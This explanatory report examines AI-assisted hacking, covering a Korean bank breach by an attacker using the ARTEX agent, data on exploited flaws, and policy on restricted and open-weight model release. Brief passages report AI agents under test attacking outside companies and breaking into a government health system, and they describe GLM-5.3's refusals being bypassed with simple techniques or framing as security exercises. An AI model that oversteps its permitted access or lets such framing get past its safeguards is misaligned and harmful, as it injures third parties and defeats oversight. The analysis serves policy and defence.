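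The security company CrowdStrike traced the attacks to servers where the attacker had left his AI chat histories in folders that anyone could open. He mainly used ARTEX, a free network-testing agent that a Chinese security engineer published in 2026. ARTEX needs an outside language model, and the attacker mostly connected it to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model. He also used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, and ran some of its sessions on the open-weight GLM-5.3 and on Grok 4.6.

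It is unclear how much Anthropic's models contributed. News reports say the attacker asked Claude for help, but Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) notes that BleepingComputer, the news site whose story it summarises, did not name the model used in the remaining sessions. CrowdStrike thinks he reached DeepSeek through a reseller rather than running it himself. He could have downloaded it, so cutting off the reseller would not necessarily have stopped him.

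ARTEX's developer withdrew the program on 8 October and said there would be no more public versions, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Anyone who already had a copy could keep using it. Three weeks later, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reported that an espionage group had used ARTEX against several high-value targets.

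### Was the attacker a non-expert?

The evidence does not clearly show that this attacker lacked training, though many people took the attacks as proof that training no longer matters. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that AI had made it possible to hack with ease "even without specialized skills".

CrowdStrike believes the attacker behind the South Korean bank breaches may be a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province. The details come from a session in which the user asked for help writing a security researcher's CV that described the results of the hacking. The user gave his age as 26 and his university as the South China University of Technology, but had earlier entered a birth date that would make him 19 (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). CrowdStrike says the details probably belong to the attacker but can't confirm it. As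 of 8 October, nobody had named or charged a suspect (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*). South Korean police were still considering whether a group was responsible.

If the CV is accurate, the attacker was not a beginner. The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) reports that the same Telegram username had appeared in earlier vulnerability research on an online marketplace and in a suspected attack on a Chinese payment platform. His servers also held a Chinese-language document with instructions for the model on how to carry out a penetration test, and police found that most of the 28 internet addresses they had linked to the attacks were used to hide his traces. But people exaggerate on CVs, and he may have used AI for the earlier work too.

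Other evidence points to inexperience. He left his own records open to the public, and he had to ask an AI where criminals sell Korean data. Bot Mutiny reports that he had no specific plan for making money. But someone can be skilled at breaking into networks and still not know how to hide the crime or profit from it.

The attacker could probably have carried out some attacks without AI, so the case is better evidence that AI lets one person do far more than that it lets non-experts attack. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told reporters that AI allows "one human to target many customers in a very short period of time".

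The banks' defences matter too, since a similar campaign against better-prepared firms might have failed. The chairman of South Korea's Financial Services Commission admitted that the official response to AI-assisted attacks had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

### Other attacks

Several other cases involve attackers of limited skill, but none clearly involves a complete beginner who found and used a new flaw. The group that broke into more than 600 firewalls relied on weak passwords, and the novices in Cisco Talos's study had little success with the tools they built.

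The threat-tracking firm Recorded Future (2026) found that attacks using AI became more visible in the first half of 2026, but that AI mostly added to established methods. Attackers used models more for particular jobs, such as writing and delivering malware, than for whole attacks. The firm expects AI to make exploits easier to build, especially for skilled operators. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents.

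Agents have also broken into systems when nobody intended an attack. Australian officials said in September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health system in June. Smalley reports that OpenAI didn't tell them until weeks later, when it wrote to a general public email address. The harm in this case came from carelessness by specialists, not by non-experts.

These cases are a poor sample. Investigators usually can't tell whether an attacker used AI. CrowdStrike could tell in the Korean case because the attacker carelessly left his chats in the open. A careful attacker using the same tools would look like any other intruder, and a beginner who tried and failed would probably go unnoticed.

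### Why there has been no surge

Models can find flaws cheaply and write exploits quickly, yet the number of exploited flaws has risen by less than a fifth. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have dealt with the extra flaws at their usual pace, or that attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale or in ways that the catalogues capture. They say it isn't possible to tell from the records which explanation is right.

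The time vendors take to write patches has hardly changed, which fits the idea that defenders kept pace. But Sultan (2026), in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, reports that organisations were taking longer to fix flaws that attackers were already using. If so many systems remained open, good defence can't be the main reason attackers left them alone.

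Attackers may need more time. The strongest public evidence of fast exploit-writing comes from Claude Mythos Preview, to which Anthropic restricted access. The open-weight GLM-5.3 followed about four months later. In Anthropic's tests, it built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. In a separate demonstration, it developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out. Ordinary criminals have therefore been able to download a model with this ability only since about August, too late to affect most of the counts. The quick spread of ARTEX suggests that adoption takes months rather than years.

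A third possibility is that attacks have increased in places the catalogues don't cover. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on OpenEMR, a free program that doctors' practices use to keep medical records. VulnCheck published a batch of OpenEMR flaws on 8 November and set up vulnerable decoy copies of the program in seven countries. The first attack came the next day. By 27 November the decoys had recorded 1,053 attacks on eight different flaws, from only 12 internet addresses. OpenEMR's makers estimate that 100,000 medical providers use it, yet on 4 December CISA's catalogue listed none of its flaws.

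The Korean attacks are probably missing from the catalogues as well. CVE records mostly cover software that many organisations install, so a flaw in one bank's own service for loan brokers would usually not have a record. The catalogues also count each flaw once, however many victims attackers use it against. So if AI lets attackers use the same flaws against many more organisations, the harm could multiply while the number of exploited flaws stays flat.

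But catalogues have always omitted many attacks on small victims. If they omitted half of all exploited flaws in both 2025 and 2026, and the true number doubled, the catalogued number would double too. A surge could go unseen only if the catalogues now omit a larger share than before. This might be happening, because obscure software becomes worth attacking when its flaws are easier to find, but nobody has measured it.

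The best-supported explanation for the period up to mid-2026 is that attackers were never short of flaws. Zero Day Clock's list of flaws that attackers were trying in the first week of September includes some published in 2017 and 2019. Attackers often don't need a flaw. CrowdStrike (2026) found that intrusions by human operators at financial institutions had risen 43% in two years as attackers exploited trusted identities and online business software. Many new flaws are also of little use to attackers because, as Rapid7 points out, whether an attack works depends on how the owner has configured the software and whether an outsider can reach the faulty code.

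On this account, another 50,000 flaws change little for attackers who already have more ways in than they can try. But AI agents also supply labour, which attackers lacked when they left poorly defended organisations alone. We would therefore expect more break-ins, but through old flaws and stolen passwords, which is roughly what happened to the 600 firewalls.

### Do gains on both sides cancel?

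Some people expect no surge at any point, because attackers and defenders get the same tools. If both search twice as fast, the argument goes, each is as likely as before to find a given flaw first. Suppose attackers find a particular flaw at an average rate of a times a year and defenders at a rate of d. The chance that attackers find it first within a year is

a / (a + d) × (1 − e^(−(a + d))).

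The first factor is the attackers' share of the total searching, which stays the same when both sides speed up equally. The second is the chance that anyone finds the flaw that year. With defenders searching three times as fast as attackers, the results are:

| Attackers' rate | Defenders' rate | Chance that attackers find it first within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 8% |
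| 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 30 | 25% |

Equal gains for attackers and defenders cancel out only in software searched so thoroughly that somebody is almost certain to find a given flaw anyway. In other software, equal gains expose more flaws to attackers, as in the early stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

Fast searching also helps defenders find flaws sooner when attackers have found them first. On average, defenders find such a flaw 33 years after attackers do at the lowest rate in the table, but only 12 days after at the highest. Users benefit if they also get the patch quickly.

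The number of zero-day attacks has held steady. This fits the view that attackers' and defenders' gains cancel out, but it seems more likely that attackers have so far gained less or made less effort. Severe flaws at least ten years old are still turning up in large numbers, so most software is probably nowhere near the last row of the table. If attackers' searches had sped up as much as defenders', zero-day attacks should therefore have increased.

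### What would tell the explanations apart

Counting exploited flaws more carefully won't settle the matter, because several explanations predict the same count. Decoy systems like VulnCheck's would help. Nobody patches a decoy, so the number of attacks on it depends on what attackers are trying and not on how well anyone defends. Comparing decoys with break-ins at real organisations separates most of the explanations:

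| Explanation | Attacks on decoys through new flaws | Break-ins at real organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders kept pace | Rise | Stay flat |
| Attackers are slow to adopt AI | Stay flat, then rise | Stay flat, then may rise |
| Catalogues miss small victims | Rise, often in obscure software | Rise, mostly at small organisations |
| Attackers were never short of flaws | Change little | May rise, through old flaws and passwords |

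The OpenEMR decoys recorded a burst of attacks on obscure software, which matches the prediction in the third row, but without a similar experiment from 2024 nobody can say whether that is new. Researchers would have to keep tracking attacks after cheap agents become common among criminals to distinguish slow adoption from an existing surplus of flaws. If attacks through new flaws still don't rise, the surplus is the better explanation.

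Break-ins are harder to count because small firms seldom publish theirs. Insurers and the companies that investigate intrusions could take a random sample of cases, including small ones, and record how the attacker got in, how old any exploited flaw was, and whether there were signs of an AI agent. For zero-days, they could also record how long the attacks went unnoticed. If attackers' and defenders' gains are cancelling out, that time should be getting shorter while the number of zero-day attacks stays about the same.

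## How small gains add up, and what delay buys

A new model is usually only somewhat better than the one before it, so its release may have no visible effect on the number of attacks. Small improvements can still add up to a large one, both within a single attack and over a series of releases.

### Attacks with many steps

An attack usually takes several steps, and a failure at any of them can end it. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened at the others, the whole attack succeeds with probability

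pⁿ.

An attacker who gets each step right 70% of the time completes an eight-step attack about 6% of the time. Two improvements of ten points per step make success more than seven times as likely:

| Success per step | Eight steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6% | 0.001% |
| 80% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 43% | 3% |
| 95% | 66% | 19% |
| 99% | 92% | 72% |

The last column matches a practice network built for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the open-weight GLM-5.2 with older closed models, which users can reach only through their makers. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. On the long network, it only matched a model almost seven months older. We would expect this wider gap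 if small weaknesses multiply over a long attack, but AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

A beginner might therefore gain almost nothing from several releases and a great deal from the next. This may help explain why Sperisen and colleagues found that an agent in April 2026 took less than an hour to solve challenges that nearly everyone with a 2025 chatbot had failed.

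The formula assumes a single attempt. An agent with a 70% chance of success at each step that can try an eight-step attack 20 times has about a 70% chance of completing it at least once. Retrying is much riskier on a company's live network than on the attacker's own copy of a program.

Some steps also depend very little on the model. Suppose the success rate of seven of the eight steps rises from 70% to 90%, while that of the last one, turning stolen data into money, stays at 5%. The attack's overall chance of success then rises from 0.4% to 2.4%, which is still low but almost six times what it was.

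Defenders can use the same arithmetic by breaking one step of an attack. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, attacked six Firefox releases using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Against the most recent releases, the model had to combine a flaw revealed by these fixes with a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. The same approach failed against Chrome, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on the attempt.

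Defence also takes four steps, since someone has to find a flaw, report it, fix it and install the fix. If each step succeeds half the time, users are protected against 6% of flaws. If each succeeds 70% of the time, they are protected against 24%. A model that helps only with finding flaws improves one of the four steps.

### Comparing each model with the last

Gains also accumulate from one release to the next. Suppose 1,000 people can carry out a certain attack with today's model, and each new release raises that number by 10%. After ten releases, the number is 1,000 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 2,600. Each release looks like a minor change from the one before because none adds more than about 240 people.

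A trial would probably miss each of these gains. If 20% of novices succeed with the old model and 22% with the new one, researchers would need about 6,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RAND's chatbot trial had 157 people in total. But if ten releases in a row each raised the success rate by a tenth, it would reach 52%. Comparing the latest model with the original would then take only about 32 people in each group, and it would measure the total change, which is what matters to potential victims.

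The success rate can't grow by 10% per release forever, because it can't exceed 100%. An old model becomes less useful to attackers as people fix the flaws it can find, so a fair comparison with a newer one should test both on current software.

Some steps from one model to the next are larger. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. A comparison with the previous model would show a jump that large.

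### The dispute over marginal risk

Developers who defend a release often compare it with what is already available. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that, without such a model, researchers could already find many of the bugs Mythos was finding, often at lower cost. Aisle, the company that works with curl, said its agents had outperformed Mythos in several tests. If so, withholding Mythos prevented less harm than its results suggested.

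Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, took this argument further in early October. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if anyone could have downloaded Mythos Preview in April. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change. His main evidence was that little seemed to have changed in the month since GLM-5.3 gave everyone similar abilities.

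Lambert (2026) returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after the PHP flaws and several other critical ones had become known. He largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" was a poor word for what would be an expensive and difficult adjustment. A month without disaster is weak evidence, since criminals need time to adopt a new tool, but it does count against predictions of immediate catastrophe.

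The objection to judging releases this way is that nobody judges the total. Let Sᵢ be the number of people who can carry out an attack after release i. Adding up the effects of n releases gives

(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + … + (Sₙ − Sₙ₋₁) = Sₙ − S₀.

Developers can therefore measure each release against the last without losing information, provided somebody adds up the results. This fails if they treat any increase below some limit as acceptable. If the limit is 10% per release, ten releases can raise the total by about 160% without anyone having decided that so large an increase was acceptable.

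When two rivals release equally capable models at the same time, each can truthfully say that withholding its own model would change nothing, because attackers could use the other one. The marginal risk of each release is then zero, even though the two releases together give attackers a new ability.

Something close to this happened in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, and that AISI concluded the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview could therefore delay the spread of these abilities only for a limited time.

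Marginal risk is still the right measure for a company deciding what to do with one model, because the company controls only the risk that model adds. A government that can set rules for every developer should compare a world with all the releases to a world with none. Many disagreements about marginal risk come from using figures suited to one of these decisions to make the other.

### Developers' thresholds

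The leading AI companies have set levels of hacking ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Lbath and colleagues note that the companies mostly decide for themselves, with their own tests, whether a model has reached these levels.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels. A model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to attacking on a large scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

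These levels don't move when a new model comes out, so a long series of small gains will eventually cross them. The framework is more explicit for biological and chemical weapons, where it compares the help a novice gets with the tools available in 2021. But a model just below High, or between High and Critical, may help many more beginners than its predecessor did without triggering any new requirement.

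The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Without such a clause, a careful company might lose customers to a careless one without preventing any attacks. But the clause brings back the moving baseline, because one developer's weak safeguards can become a reason for the next to weaken its own.

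The accident of July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing attacked outside companies, is some evidence about the Critical level. Lbath and colleagues note that Hugging Face, one of the victims and a host of AI models, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates such models, independently confirmed it. The first test for Critical requires a model to exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human direction. The agents did exploit unknown flaws without human direction, but attacks on several systems don't establish that they can do so in many well-defended ones.

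### What can be undone

Once a maintainer properly fixes a flaw, it normally stays fixed for everyone who installs the patch. A company that offers a model through its own servers can also correct mistakes by watching for misuse, banning users, improving the safeguards or withdrawing the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently gives up these options when it releases a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work.

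*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes the same property from a user's side. Vonk often recommends running models on one's own computer because nobody can then take them away, raise their price or quietly change them, but this also means nobody can take them away from a criminal.

A model can become less useful to attackers after its release. Suppose an open-weight model can find 60 of a program's 100 flaws. If the maintainers run the same model and fix all 60, it will find flaws only in copies whose owners haven't installed the patches. If a new version introduces 20 similar flaws, the model can probably find about 12 of them, so the maintainers have to repeat the search for every release.

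Over longer periods, the question is whether attackers catch up with the best-equipped defenders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines what happens as training an AI model gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Falling costs let more people afford a model of a given quality (the access effect) and let everyone get a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

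Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion today, and the price falls tenfold each year. A company that spends $1 billion has the ability now, one that spends $10 million has it in two years, and one that spends $1 million has it in three. By then the ability has spread, but the first company is still far ahead, because its $1 billion buys a model that would have cost $1 trillion at the start.

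Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest developers will usually discover dangerous abilities first, and could use their lead to find vulnerabilities before people with weaker models exploit them. They add that a lead can shrink when a task has a performance ceiling. Once a classifier recognises more than 99% of handwritten digits, for example, further improvement hardly matters and others catch up.

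Finding flaws in existing software might have such a ceiling, because a program contains a limited number of them. In August, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored about the same at finding flaws (84.5% and 83.8%), but GLM-5.3 scored much lower at building attacks (54.4% and 78%). These scores are consistent with a ceiling on finding flaws, but also with small differences adding up over a long task. If building an attack took eight steps, success rates of about 93% and 97% on each step would produce roughly the same gap.

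A ceiling need not hurt defenders if the leaders reach it first and get the flaws fixed, because those who catch up later will find little left in updated software. Flaws that the leaders only list will still be open for the latecomers to find.

For non-experts, the falling cost of training matters less than which models developers release for free. Pilz and colleagues point out that when developers publish a model's weights, others can skip the cost of training. A beginner doesn't need $1 million to train a model if a developer who spent far more has put one online.

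### Restricted release

Restricted release is meant to give defenders a temporary lead that they can use to make lasting repairs. Chmura (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, withheld it from commercial release, and launched Project Glasswing to make it available for defensive work. Anthropic chose the partners, and the public couldn't sign up.

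*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes a plan for AI developers, software companies, security researchers, open-source maintainers and governments to find and patch flaws before users of next-generation models found them. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a test of exploiting real vulnerabilities, while Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, scored 66.6%.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This shows that the partners used their head start, but finding a vulnerability protects nobody until it is patched, and by November maintainers had fixed only a small share of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

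The Chinese company Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 for a much shorter time. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Selected partners got access first. An AI governance researcher told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before.

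Two weeks is enough time to test a model but not to repair much of the world's software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Screening and monitoring don't help when attackers run the model on their own computers. Refusals are weak protection too. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other evidence also suggests that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. Vonk puts the price of removing them at about $1,200. No provider refused requests from Ament and colleagues when they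 described the Firefox attacks as a security exercise.

Little direct evidence supports vetted access either. Companies already check users' identities, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether this reduces misuse. An identity check may deter someone who fears arrest, and it helps investigators after any misuse, but it can't show what a customer intends to do.

### How long the head start lasts

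Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from four to fourteen months, partly because they measure different things. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2 had similar hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with the best closed models on a combined index of security tests.

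| Source | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short tasks and practice networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Index of security tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Twelve security benchmarks | about 8 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | First documented work on real software, mostly correct | about 10 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | First documented work on real software, expert precision | about 14 months |

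The two longest delays cover finding and proving flaws without human help. Lbath and colleagues treat them as upper limits, because a model counts only after someone has used it on real software and published the results, whereas an attacker could start using it on the day of release. The shorter estimates are therefore a better guide to when attackers could get an ability, and the longer ones to when there is public proof that it works. AISI also found that the delay, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had since shrunk.

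Mythos Preview's head start was near the short end, at about four months. GLM-5.3 then built exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Each model made 410 attempts, and the difference was six successes, which could easily be chance. GLM-5.3's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 percentage points lower than Mythos Preview's to 3 points higher.

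A second set of 100 tasks required taking full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of them and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero. In July, AISI had warned that its estimates couldn't predict whether open models would match the sudden gains of April. GLM-5.3, an open model, matched them on these two tests in August.

### Is it long enough?

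Whether a few months make people safer depends on how quickly the flaws found in that time reach users as installed patches. If partners find flaws at a steady rate during a head start of H days, and it takes L days from finding a flaw until half of its users have the patch, then by the end half of users are protected against a share

(H − L) / H

of the flaws found. If L is longer than H, the share is zero.

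Repair takes about 108 days, the middle of the range in the Zero Day Initiative's records. Half of users have the patch after another 27 days with silent updates or 41 with manual ones, so L is about 135 or 149 days. The table compares these with a fast software owner who needs only 30 days in total. That figure is invented, but a browser maker could probably match it. The table assumes that somebody eventually repairs every flaw.

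| Head start | Fast owner | Typical repair, silent updates | Typical repair, manual updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 months | 86% | 36% | 29% |
| 14 months | 93% | 68% | 65% |

A four-month head start is very useful to owners who patch quickly. With typical repair times, half of users still don't have the patch when the four months end, even for a flaw that a partner found on the first day. They may get it a couple of weeks later, so the head start still reduces their exposure, but attackers can download a comparable model before then. If maintainers repair only a quarter of the flaws reported to them, the best figure in the last two columns falls from 68% to 17%.

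Finding flaws early helps as much as having a longer head start. If partners found every flaw in the first month of a seven-month head start, half of the machines that update silently would have the patch for even the last flaw about six weeks before the head start ended. Lbath and colleagues therefore advise organisations with early access to search their most exposed code first.

The calculation assumes the head start ends as soon as an open-weight model arrives. In practice, criminals take time to adopt new tools, which gives defenders some extra weeks or months. But partners mostly search important software with capable owners. A restricted release does much less for an obscure plugin, because its maintainer probably has no access to the model.

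### Small defenders are shut out too

Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that restrictive policies make people less safe. Defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation, so defenders have more to gain from a new tool. Attackers can also download open models and remove the safeguards, so they are unlikely to rely on closed models whose makers watch for abuse. Saxe would therefore make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to misuse.

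The point about skilled attackers hardly applies to beginners, who can't already break into any organisation they want. Attackers also don't reliably avoid closed models. The group that broke into more than 600 firewalls used commercial AI services, and Anthropic has repeatedly found criminals among its own users. Saxe's case is stronger as an argument for monitoring. A closed model that detects and blocks some attackers is safer than an open one that blocks none, and it reaches far more defenders than a model restricted to chosen partners.

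Safeguards on public models can block defenders as well as attackers, because investigating an attack involves many of the same questions as planning one. Axios reports that Hugging Face turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 while investigating a break-in, because safeguards had kept American models from helping. Axios also reports that OpenAI has responded to this problem by loosening the restrictions on GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work.

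A large company can apply for special access and pay staff to handle the paperwork. A volunteer who maintains a plugin for 40,000 websites may not know that such programmes exist. That volunteer gets almost no head start in searching their own code, because a comparable model becomes available to them and to attackers on the same day. The delay still spares their users some months of attacks with the new model, and the volunteer may benefit when a partner with early access repairs a component the plugin relies on.

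Small maintainers can run open-weight models privately, without sending unpublished code to another company, which they can't do with restricted models. Open-weight models can also be very cheap to run, and attackers pay the same low prices. AISI estimates that a long test run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Developers could narrow the gap by offering vetted access to maintainers of small projects as well as to the owners of critical software. Maintainers can prove they control a project by changing its code, which is better evidence of a defensive purpose than a passport. But access alone could leave a volunteer with fifty confirmed flaws and no time to fix them. Lbath and colleagues advise funders to spend more on reviewing and writing patches than on finding more flaws.
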